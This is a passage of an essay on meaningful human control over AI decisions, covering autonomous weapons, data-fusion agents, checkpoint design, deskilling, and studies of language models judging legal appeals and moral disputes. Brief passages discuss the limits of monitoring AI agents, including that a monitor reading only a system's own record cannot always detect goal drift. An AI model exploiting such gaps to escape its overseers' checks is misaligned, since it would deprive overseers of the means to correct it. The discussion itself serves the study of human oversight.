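Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners have argued for years about step 4 as it applies to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many agree that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force but disagree about what makes control meaningful. One proposal relies on correct planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures. Other writers insist that a person make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

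Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer an account of control that does not depend on how close the person is to the attack. They argue that closeness is not enough because a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is present and causes the attack, but has too little information to control it. Another soldier might have a real choice but not know what the weapon can and cannot do.

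Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions. Roughly, a person controls what she does if she acts from a way of deciding that is her own and that would respond to a good reason to act differently. This does not require a will free from ordinary causes, so handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically remove anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two conditions.

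Under the tracking condition, the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, it should always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. In their summary of the account, Li and colleagues add that this person should understand the system and its consequences.

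Suppose a hospital wants to avoid giving antibiotics to patients who merely have a fever after an operation. If the model's scores rise with every fever, whatever its cause, the system does not track that reason, and a doctor's signature on each order does not change this. Suppose instead that the scores do separate the two kinds of patient, and that the head of a clinical committee understood the model's errors when approving the threshold. Both conditions could then hold for a blood test that the system orders at three in the morning with no doctor looking. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the conditions necessary, so a system that meets them might still be out of control for some other reason.)

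A system can track a reason without understanding it. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone responds to the reason not to crush people. The account therefore appeals to anyone who doubts that machines judge. Tracing is also a far weaker requirement than Brian Cantwell Smith's demand that somebody take responsibility for every inference. But designers can build in a response only to reasons they foresaw or their data reflected. When a new reason arises, a system that cannot judge may miss it, which is Aristotle's difficulty again. How often this happens depends on how varied the surroundings are. So on this account a human decision at every step is not a general requirement, but this doesn't show that any particular system can do without one.

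### When the deciding happens too far away

Davidovic does not require a human decision at every step either, but objects to agents that leave human judgement too far from the result. These agents do data fusion, combining feeds from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield. A commander might tell an agent built on a language model that a hostage may be in one of several trucks. The agent searches the feeds, finds that three cameras caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and reports the most likely truck.

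In older systems, programmers decided in advance when the software should stop and ask a person. This newer kind of agent decides for itself when to ask, and its language model has to interpret even a written instruction to ask. The agent also retains information from earlier engagements, so it may treat two situations differently that look the same to a human observer. The observer then cannot tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

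Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement should form part of an ordinary explanation of why this target was hit and not another. A person who merely approves the strike may not satisfy this requirement. Davidovic compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who hears from the police that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The police leave out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The prosecutor wrote and submitted the charge, but anyone trying to explain the mistake would look at what the police left out.

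This is a problem for the view that judgement during design and testing is always enough, and at least as much of a problem for the proposal to add a final human approval, which Davidovic calls "window-dressing" when an agent has chosen the evidence. Watching the agent as it works would not help much either, because there is too much to follow. Supervisors would need another AI tool to monitor it for them, and would end up judging whether that tool works instead of whether a target is legitimate.

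The requirement is less exact than it looks, because the explanation depends on the question. The commander's order may well explain why the army hit a truck rather than a bridge, while the agent's reading of the data explains why it hit this particular truck. Commanders have always relied on intelligence officers who leave things out, but an officer should have seen that the alibi mattered and can be asked why the report omitted it. If machines cannot judge, then nobody exercised judgement when a machine made the same omission. The argument is therefore strongest where choosing the evidence takes judgement, and there it is a reason not to give that task to a machine, rather than a reason to add a person at a later stage.

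Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and proposes, among other measures, tougher testing, some control software that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Policymakers who keep insisting on human control where it has no effect may neglect measures that would work better.

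### Authority over the goal

Li and colleagues hold that people must authorise a system's goals but can delegate carrying out the work, checking it and making routine decisions. If so, people have a permanent but quite narrow role. Li and colleagues call any point where outside information or human judgement enters the system an "anchor". A designer should first ask what information a check needs and whether the system's own records contain it. The designer should then ask who should check and how often, and finally who may change the goal, and the answers to all these questions vary with the task.

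| Kind of task | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check every output | Checking a mathematical proof | Write the specification and review the checking program |
| People can check a sample of outputs | Sorting online content | Design regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| A long task in which errors spread or cannot be undone | Driving a car | Set checks at intervals and before irreversible actions, and handle exceptions |
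| Setting a goal | Designing a curriculum | Decide, with analysis and advice from AI |
| Someone answerable must sign | A court ruling | Make the final decision, with the evidence, time and power to refuse |

One job can belong in several rows. When an AI agent writes software, a program can check that the code compiles, people can test samples of what the code does, and choices about the software's purpose go back to whoever has the authority to make them.

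More checks do not necessarily make a long task safer. In Li and colleagues' example of a system with a 95 per cent chance of getting each unit of work right, checks can be 13 units apart, so a task of 100 units needs eight. Suppose each check has at least a 99 per cent chance of correcting all existing errors and never introduces new ones. The chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 per cent, compared with at most 1 per cent for a single check at the end.

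The single check does better partly because only one check can fail, and partly because, in the model, it repairs 100 units of work as reliably as 13. That assumption favours the single check, because a mistake in the fourth unit is harder to correct when 96 more depend on it, and a later check cannot undo a sent message. The two figures also describe different events, since a later check could repair what an earlier one missed. The comparison still shows that the number of checks is a poor measure of safety. Li and colleagues leave open whether checks in the middle of a task are worthwhile, but want checks before irreversible actions either way.

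They call human judgement "ineliminable", but their mathematical results are about information. One result, which generalises their bibliography example, is that a monitor that reads only a system's own record cannot always tell whether the system has kept to its goal. Another is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will keep to its goal for ever, because such an algorithm would also solve Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can do. These results are reasons to bring in outside information and to keep checking during operation, but they give no reason for a person to do the checking, since a sensor or a database can supply a missing fact, and AI models can carry out checks that cover a limited period or give only a probability.

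The permanent role for people comes from their authority over a goal, which Li and colleagues treat as a status that institutions grant. They limit their claim to AI systems that serve human purposes. On this view, a program cannot authorise a hospital's threshold, just as a brilliant visitor cannot vote in parliament. This argument is convincing, but it would be equally convincing if the program had excellent judgement, so it does not depend on the claim that machines only calculate. It also leaves open whether the people in authority have chosen well, which Li and colleagues say society has to decide.

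An organisation can have authority over a decision without any of its staff being present when it is made. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible, although none of its staff had made the statement.

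### How delegation might wear judgement away

Delegating decisions may do harm over a career even if each delegation looks harmless. The law professor Thomas A. Smith argues this for the case that most favours machines, in which their advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he accepts that following such advice is often rational. But an official who follows it for years may lose the abilities on which meaningful control depends, especially in an institution that asks for reasons only from those who depart from a recommendation. Kant attributed people's dependence on the guidance of others to a lack of courage. Thomas Smith replies that telling people to be braver will not help here, because every decision to defer was sound.

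Other writers describe the same loss without assuming that the machine is better. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, credits the philosopher Shannon Vallor with the idea of moral deskilling, in which people become worse at moral decisions because they stop practising them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* compares the loss to losing one's sense of direction after relying on a navigation system. Kaas (2024), in *The perfect technological storm*, accepts Brian Cantwell Smith's view that machines reckon and do not judge, and worries that people will become morally complacent about decisions that involve machines.

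Moser and colleagues think the damage goes beyond lost skill, because people's idea of what judging is will also change. They argue that although people can calculate as part of judging, calculation leaves no room for judgement. An organisation that wants a machine to take over a decision must put everything relevant into a form the machine can process, and whatever does not fit is left out. They call this "ontological assimilation". A fitness watch, for example, turns health into a summary of data points and encourages its wearer to meet a standard that somebody else built in. On their account, programming good values into a machine makes matters worse, because somebody must first turn the values into something fixed and measurable. They would presumably say the same about the hospital's ratio of nine to one.

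The watch is a fair example of people adopting a measure and forgetting what it leaves out. It is hard to know how much AI is to blame, because people did the same with school grades and bathroom scales, and Moser and colleagues offer illustrations rather than measurements. Their description of machines is also partly out of date. They say reckoning is insensitive to context, but a language model can change its answer when a user mentions an allergy. They want business schools to teach judgement and to stop presenting calculation as a substitute for it, but they don't ask for a person at every stage.

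If judgement wears away without practice, putting a person in the loop may not preserve it. A nurse who accepts or rejects alerts all day is not practising diagnosis. Doctors would keep the skill better by diagnosing some patients from start to finish without the model, though if the model is better, those patients would get worse diagnoses. Working through old cases with the model's answer hidden would do less harm. Thomas Smith concludes that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design, and expects its benefits to become harder to measure as machines improve.

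The worry does bear indirectly on step 4. People can judge well in advance only if they know from experience what the cases are like. The committee that sets a sepsis threshold today has members who have seen patients die of a missed infection. If the model makes the decisions about individual patients for twenty years, the next committee may not have such members. The hospital's reliance on deciding in advance would then have made those advance decisions less reliable.

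Thomas Smith also gives a reason for human decisions that doesn't depend on skill. When people decide their own affairs, they can weigh the value of taking part for themselves. Chang would go further and return hard choices to the person whose life they will shape. When an official decides about someone else, that person has a claim to a decision by an office that is accountable for it. A judge may use a machine's analysis but must adopt it, not merely sign it, which presumably means being able to defend it as the judge's own. The claim belongs to the litigant, so the judge cannot give it up to save time. It applies to court rulings and perhaps to decisions about benefits or visas. It doesn't seem to apply to training a model, where there is no litigant.

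Even a conscientious judge could lose control earlier in the process. Thomas Smith warns that a system that prepares the record can determine which questions the judge sees, and that a review of the results would not reveal this. Davidovic's prosecutor example raises the same problem. The argument for human presence at an earlier stage is good here, because the judge has nothing to adopt or reject on a question that never reaches them.

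### Adding a person by reflex

Crootof and colleagues, three law professors who say they disagree about how far to trust algorithms, agree that lawmakers add people to automated systems carelessly. They trace the habit to lists of what people and machines are each better at. Engineers have drawn up such lists since 1951 and nicknamed them MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Machines are fast and consistent, while people cope with the unexpected, so lawmakers add a person to the machine and expect the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap. A person and a machine working together form a new system with its own faults, such as a misleading display or a hasty handover.

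US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact. This nominally gave control to the driver, who is better at handling surprises, but left almost no time to respond. When two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight controls. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about those controls, so the pilots' training materials said too little about them for the pilots to use their judgement properly.

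Crootof and colleagues also point out that people are involved throughout automated systems. They choose the design and the data, pose the question and act on the answer. Whether a lift has a human in the loop depends on whether its task is defined as moving between floors or as taking somebody where they want to go. In one sense, there is always a human at every stage, without any law requiring it. The important questions are which decisions those people make and whether they can make them well.

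A lawmaker should therefore say what the person is for, and Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles. The person may correct the machine's mistakes, take over or stop the system in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take the blame. They may also stand in for human values in general, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the machine. Only some of these roles need judgement. Someone whose job is to slow a process down succeeds just by taking time. So a human may belong at some stage for reasons unrelated to what the machine lacks. The roles can also conflict, since a person who adds dignity or delay may make the decisions less accurate.

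Systems also differ in how much influence their design allows the person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this using Turing's oracle machine, a computer that can pause and query something outside itself. The paper treats the human as the oracle and examines how much the human's answers can change. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only stop the machine. In "endpoint action", the machine makes one query that matters, then halts and gives the answer as its output. In "involved interaction", the machine makes several such queries, with no limit fixed in advance, and continues its work after each answer.

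A program that plans a car journey can involve the driver in three ways. If it shows the driver one route to accept or reject, the driver is a trivial monitor. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, that is endpoint action. In involved interaction, the driver helps decide from the start where and when to travel, how many stops to make and which kind of road to prefer. By Baum and Laux's test, a driver whose approval is mandatory is in the loop even as a trivial monitor. Chiodo and colleagues add that this driver contributes nothing to the route.

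A mathematically possible method can still be impractical. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2 to the power 20, or about a million, possible sets of answers, so in theory the program could skip the questions, list about a million routes and let the driver choose. That list would be too long for anyone to use, whereas most people could answer twenty questions.

Chiodo and colleagues apply the scheme to the crash in March 2018 in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The driver could brake or take over but could not otherwise influence the software. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but nobody had programmed the software to recognise people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, and it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds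 before the impact. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and liability fell on the driver, not Uber. Chiodo and colleagues find failures in the software, the working arrangements, the interface, the driver and the law. A second person in the driver's role would have addressed at most one of these failures.

They favour involved interaction rather than fewer people in the system, because each question shows the person something about what the machine is doing and gives them a chance to introduce a value or a fact. Their formalism supports this only as a possibility, since it shows how much a person could contribute but not how good the contributions will be. They also acknowledge that long interactions tire people, and that many small questions can add up to very little influence. Experiments are needed to find out how well human reviewers do in practice.

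More involvement also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a driver chooses one of three routes, it is easy to say what the driver decided. If the driver and the program have exchanged forty questions and answers, investigators can learn more from the record about how they arrived at the route, but it is harder to tell whose contribution led to the accident. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, though they argue for this claim rather than prove it. Investigators could sometimes reduce the trade-off by rerunning the program with one answer changed to see whether the route changes. But they could not replay the driver's side of the exchange, and the driver might have answered the remaining questions differently after that change.

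## How AI systems perform on tasks that call for judgement

Researchers have tested AI systems on many of the decisions that people give as examples of judgement, such as ruling on an appeal, settling who was to blame for a quarrel and choosing who gets a kidney. Most of these decisions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers compare the system's decisions with people's, or change one detail of a case and see whether the decision changes. Neither method is conclusive, because the people may have decided badly and the changed detail may be a good reason to decide differently.

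### A general on appeal

In an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn published in 2016, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether a conviction required proof that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. About half the judges received an earlier appeal decision that required such proof, and the others received one that did not. In both groups, the decision was persuasive but not binding, so the judges had no rule for how much weight to give it.

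Spamann and Klöhn also varied the general's character. In one version he deeply regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission. In the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character had little or no legal bearing on whether he had aided the crimes, yet the judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant general. The earlier decision had no detectable effect on them.

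In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant's character. The model was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the general's conviction when the precedent favoured him, and his character made no significant difference. The model and the judges differed most when a sympathetic general faced an unfavourable precedent. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time.

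GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. It worked partly from summaries because the trial judgment was too long for it. When Posner and Saran reran the experiment on newer models, Gemini 3 Pro, which could process all the documents, again followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character. But Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the sympathetic general, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one of its two settings.

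Readers disagree about whether the model or the judges showed better judgement. A formalist, who thinks that judges should decide by legal materials alone, will say that the model weighed the precedent and ignored a distraction, while the judges did the opposite. A legal realist, who thinks that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from the law for moral or practical reasons, may regard what the formalist calls bias as mercy. Posner and Saran lean towards the judges. Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students, who followed precedent much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran argue that few people would prefer students to experienced judges.

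That argument is weaker than it sounds. Experienced judges may be better than students at most of the job but worse at ignoring a defendant's manners in an hour-long exercise. GPT-4o also did not reason much like a student. When explaining their decisions, 63 per cent of the students mentioned policy, but the model never did. The realist reading also has a problem, because none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Perhaps they thought the repentant general deserved mercy, or perhaps they liked him better. Only the first would be a sign of judgement, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

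Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges take sympathy into account, and it still treated the two generals alike. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction as before and gave policy reasons for the existing law. They suspect that the model has learned from legal texts the official account of judging, in which judges apply the law and give their reasons, and that those texts seldom reveal what else influences a judge.

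*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), an early summary of this work, described part of human judging as something that AI "by its nature" cannot replicate. The published paper more cautiously suggests that GPT may be unable to replicate the variety of human judges' approaches, "at least not yet". An experiment on existing models could not support a stronger claim.

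### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

Some critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is very different from a judge's ordinary work. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, answered them with a routine case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman suffers severe injuries in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law at the time capped such awards at $250,000. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

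Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took the standard to mean the state where both friends lived, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied which state was the friends' home and which was the site of the accident, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, making eight versions. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-5 and later tried other models.

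| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law, as Klerman and Spamann read it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. GPT-5, only a few months newer, applied both the rule and the standard without error.

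The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases, and their departures from it had a pattern. The law called for the cap in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in 31 per cent. They avoided it more often under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation and used whatever room the law gave them to avoid doing so. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, so this view is not unusual. All the judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, and others simply made mistakes, most often about where the passenger lived.

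The Wyoming cases take little judgement, because a rule settles them. The South Dakota cases do need judgement, but it is unclear what a perfect score on them means. Posner and Saran think that the standard lets a court choose the state of the accident if enough other facts connect the case to it. One judge did so because the friends had rented the car in Kansas, the passenger had been treated there and the driver had inherited property there. The judge called the argument based on the friends' shared home state "trivial". If that reading of the standard is permissible, the judge made no error, and GPT-5's score shows only that it agreed with Klerman and Spamann.

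In one of the opinions that Posner and Saran reproduce, GPT-5 gave reasons as well as naming a state. It noted that the driver's later move to South Dakota made no difference, and it distinguished a case that the defence relied on. Sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones is a large part of applying a standard, and lawyers would recognise this as a competent attempt.

But GPT-5 also chose the friends' home state in all 100 South Dakota runs. The judges disagreed with one another, whereas 100 runs of one model are closer to one opinion repeated 100 times. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn of "ambiguity collapse", in which a model gives a single meaning to a term that legitimately has several, and so bypasses the people who would otherwise have argued about it. They accept that someone often has to pick a meaning, as a judge must to decide a case.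 But other judges can pick a different meaning, and an appeal court can hear both sides. If every court in South Dakota used the same model, the model's standard would in practice become a rule that no legislature had passed.

Both of Posner and Saran's experiments required only a verdict and a short explanation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Polish exam that qualifies lawyers to decide disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice paper, but none passed the practical paper, in which candidates have two hours to write a full judgment on a set of facts. The models cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly. When Karp and colleagues had models mark the scripts, the marks often differed from the official committee's. GPT-4.1 also failed to apply a simple rule that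 GPT-5 applied perfectly, so the exam result is a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

### How far a good advocate sways a model

A judge should listen to arguments without simply ruling for the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026, Suttle and Lillis measured how well AI models do this. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one human judge had dissented, so competent people had disagreed about each. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Then 20 models or model settings acted as the judge, each reading the facts and one argument from each side before naming a winner.

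Because Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, each would win about half its contests if the quality of the argument made no difference. Suppose two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ contests. The judge's persuadability for that pair is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, this measure is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far the better advocate's win rate is above one half. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

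Which advocate argued each side affected every model's decisions. The strongest advocate beat the weakest about 63 per cent of the time with the least persuadable model as judge, and 90 per cent with the most persuadable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the figure was between 66 and 79 per cent, depending on the model and settings. These cases had divided appeal judges, so a good argument should sometimes tip the decision, but at 90 per cent, someone who knew which advocate had written each argument could usually predict the winner without reading the facts.

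A low score is not always a good sign, because a judge that tossed a coin would score close to zero. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest score for any pairing of strongest and weakest, with its reasoning set to the minimum. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models that appear hard to persuade may just be bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The main experiment had no human judges for comparison, but they are presumably persuadable too, since litigants pay a great deal for good barristers.

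Suttle and Lillis reran the contests after giving the advocates the arguments that lawyers had made in the real cases. If the better advocates had been winning mainly because they had better arguments, this should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The scores barely changed for most of the judges, so presentation may matter a good deal. A court that used such a model would therefore have to consider whether one side could afford a better AI advocate than the other.

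### The same quarrel, told differently

A sound verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this on 2,939 everyday quarrels posted to a Reddit forum where strangers say who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 each judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither. The researchers then had another model rewrite the stories without changing the underlying conflict. They also changed the instructions for a smaller sample.

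| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three repeat runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The narration, retold without the forum's language in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| The place of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
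| The instructions, which disappeared altogether | 55.0% |

The models ignored trivial details about as well as their own inconsistency allowed. An added remark can be real evidence, such as that the other person has done this before, so some of those changes may be reasonable. A retelling in the third person is harder to classify. It keeps the events but loses the narrator's voice, and human readers might also react differently to it. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt tells the model nothing about the quarrel, so nobody could defend a change of verdict on that ground. (The last figure in the table needs some caution. Without instructions the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to sort into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of it agreed with each other only two-thirds of the time.)

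In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." His described conduct stayed the same, but three models now blamed him, and Claude called him paternalistic.

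Verdicts changed most often when the models had first said that nobody was to blame. Rewriting the story changed 54 per cent of those verdicts, compared with 9 per cent of verdicts that blamed the other party. Part of the instability therefore comes from cases with more than one defensible answer, but knowing this does little to help a person who asks once and gets a confident answer. Across all the rewritten stories, 58 per cent of the changed verdicts switched between blaming the narrator and not blaming them.

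Four reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read the working of three of them and found that the models reconsidered most often in the cases where their verdicts were least stable. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the car-crash results show that such a weakness can disappear quickly. The test will stay useful because anyone can repeat it on a new model.

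### Who gets the kidney

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the one available kidney. Patient A has no history of harming their own health, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs but has since stopped. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the models' answers with those people had given in an earlier study.

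People and models agreed almost exactly that patients like B were responsible for their behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. They disagreed about who should get the kidney. Of the people, 67.6 per cent gave it to Patient A, while reasoning models did so 9.4 per cent of the time and other models 24.7 per cent. The models usually answered that the recipient should be chosen at random. They also rated deciding by Patient B's past as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

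Hosseini and colleagues call the difference a gap between judgement and consequence, but they do not treat it as an inconsistency. A person can believe that smokers are responsible for smoking and that hospitals should not ration care by blame. When the reasoning models rated Patient B highly responsible and then chose at random, their written reasoning usually included the responsibility but put equal treatment first. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus for allocating organs by behaviour. The models' disagreement with two-thirds of the public is therefore not evidence of bad judgement, and may only reflect a different moral view.

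The models arguably did better than the people on one point. They held Patient B much less responsible when B could not easily have learned of the risk, whereas the people's answers hardly changed. Most accounts of responsibility treat that difficulty as important.

In another version of the case, the patients needed a hip replacement, and the models were told that smoking complicates recovery from the operation. This is a medical reason to prefer Patient A, unrelated to blame. The models chose Patient A in 23 per cent of these cases, compared with 16 per cent when the patients needed a kidney, a difference that was not statistically significant across models. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning switched from always choosing at random to choosing Patient A in 85 per cent of runs, but most models continued to choose at random. A lottery may still be defensible if the complications are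 minor, but the models seem to be following a general policy more than assessing these two patients.

### Right answers and right reasons

Even a model that always chose well might have learned the accepted answers from its training text. Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, therefore distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, thinks people who credit AI with moral expertise have seen only performance.

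Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing something it has read. Haas and colleagues recommend new cases that resemble familiar ones only on the surface, such as one about artificial insemination in an unusually complicated family.

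The studies above only partly address this obstacle. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used recent posts so that fewer would be in the training data. Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 where the car-crash materials came from. It could not identify the source, though several times it confidently credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Such checks make it unlikely that the model was reproducing a memorised answer to this case, but its training data certainly included many opinions on similar ones. Any good lawyer has also read many such opinions, and nobody thinks this stops a lawyer from judging.

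Another obstacle to testing moral competence is that many details matter to a moral question and many more do not. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to vary both kinds of detail systematically. By that standard, models showed a kind of competence in the kidney study when they responded to what Patient B could have known, and a lack of it in the Reddit study when they responded to the layout of the prompt.

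The remaining obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures, which no test design can change. Haas and colleagues suggest that evaluations may have to be specific to a culture, perhaps through a global initiative. The results would then depend as much on who writes the test as on which model is tested.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise most tests for giving the model a scenario with the moral features already marked out. They propose scoring five things separately: whether the model finds the relevant features, how it weighs them, what reasons it attaches to them, whether it combines them into a coherent verdict, and whether it recognises that it needs more information. The last is especially important when decisions are left to a machine. The doctor with a sepsis alert can ask the patient about allergies, but a model may answer from an incomplete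 description without indicating that anything is missing.

### What a better score could change

Results like these bear directly on reliability, but they would be stronger evidence if later events showed who was right, as a biopsy can settle a diagnosis and the weather settles a forecast. No later event can show who should have received the kidney. In such cases, testers can check whether a model is consistent, whether it responds to the right facts and whether its reasons hold up, but the decision remains open to argument.

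These findings also bear on whether current AI systems lack judgement in the minimal sense. If a model could notice the fact that matters in an unfamiliar case and ignore the one that does not, however the question was worded, there would be little reason to say it lacked judgement in that sense. GPT-5 comes close to this standard in one narrow legal dispute, but the models in the Reddit study fell far short of it. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks that future ones might.

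The scores above cannot refute the view that judging takes commitment, because someone who holds it can accept them all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current models do not have it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closer to a testable version when it describes a facsimile as imitation without stable underlying commitments. Researchers can measure stability, and later models may be very stable. But a thermostat is stable too, so a defender of the commitment view would also want to know whether anything is at stake for a system that answers consistently.

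Posner also ends up relying on something other than test scores. In an April 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he objected that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. The same objection applies to the judges in the war-crimes experiment, who never mentioned sympathy. He was more persuasive about close calls. These could go either way, and neither a person nor a machine can claim to be more accurate, so he would rather a person tossed the coin, "so we can argue about it".

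## Whether people judge better than calculation, and whether they catch AI errors

Putting a person beside an AI system improves its decisions only if the person decides well in that role, and step 5 of the five-step argument assumes that they do. Pamuk wanted to know how often people decide well, and whether AI does worse at the same decisions. Psychologists were comparing people's judgement with formulas simple enough to work out on paper before the field of AI had a name. More recent experiments come closer to human oversight by testing whether a person who sees a machine's answer can tell when it is wrong.

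### Clinicians against formulas

Suppose a parole board wants to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its members can read the file, discuss it and form a view, or a clerk can add up points for age and previous convictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the first method clinical and the second mechanical. "Clinical" here covers anyone who combines the facts in their head.

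Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and practising psychotherapist, compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies then available, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) of 136 studies. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, though in about half the studies the two methods did roughly equally well. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl wrote that no more than 5 per cent of studies favoured the clinician. Formulas also usually cost less than experts, which is a reason to use them when the two are equally accurate.

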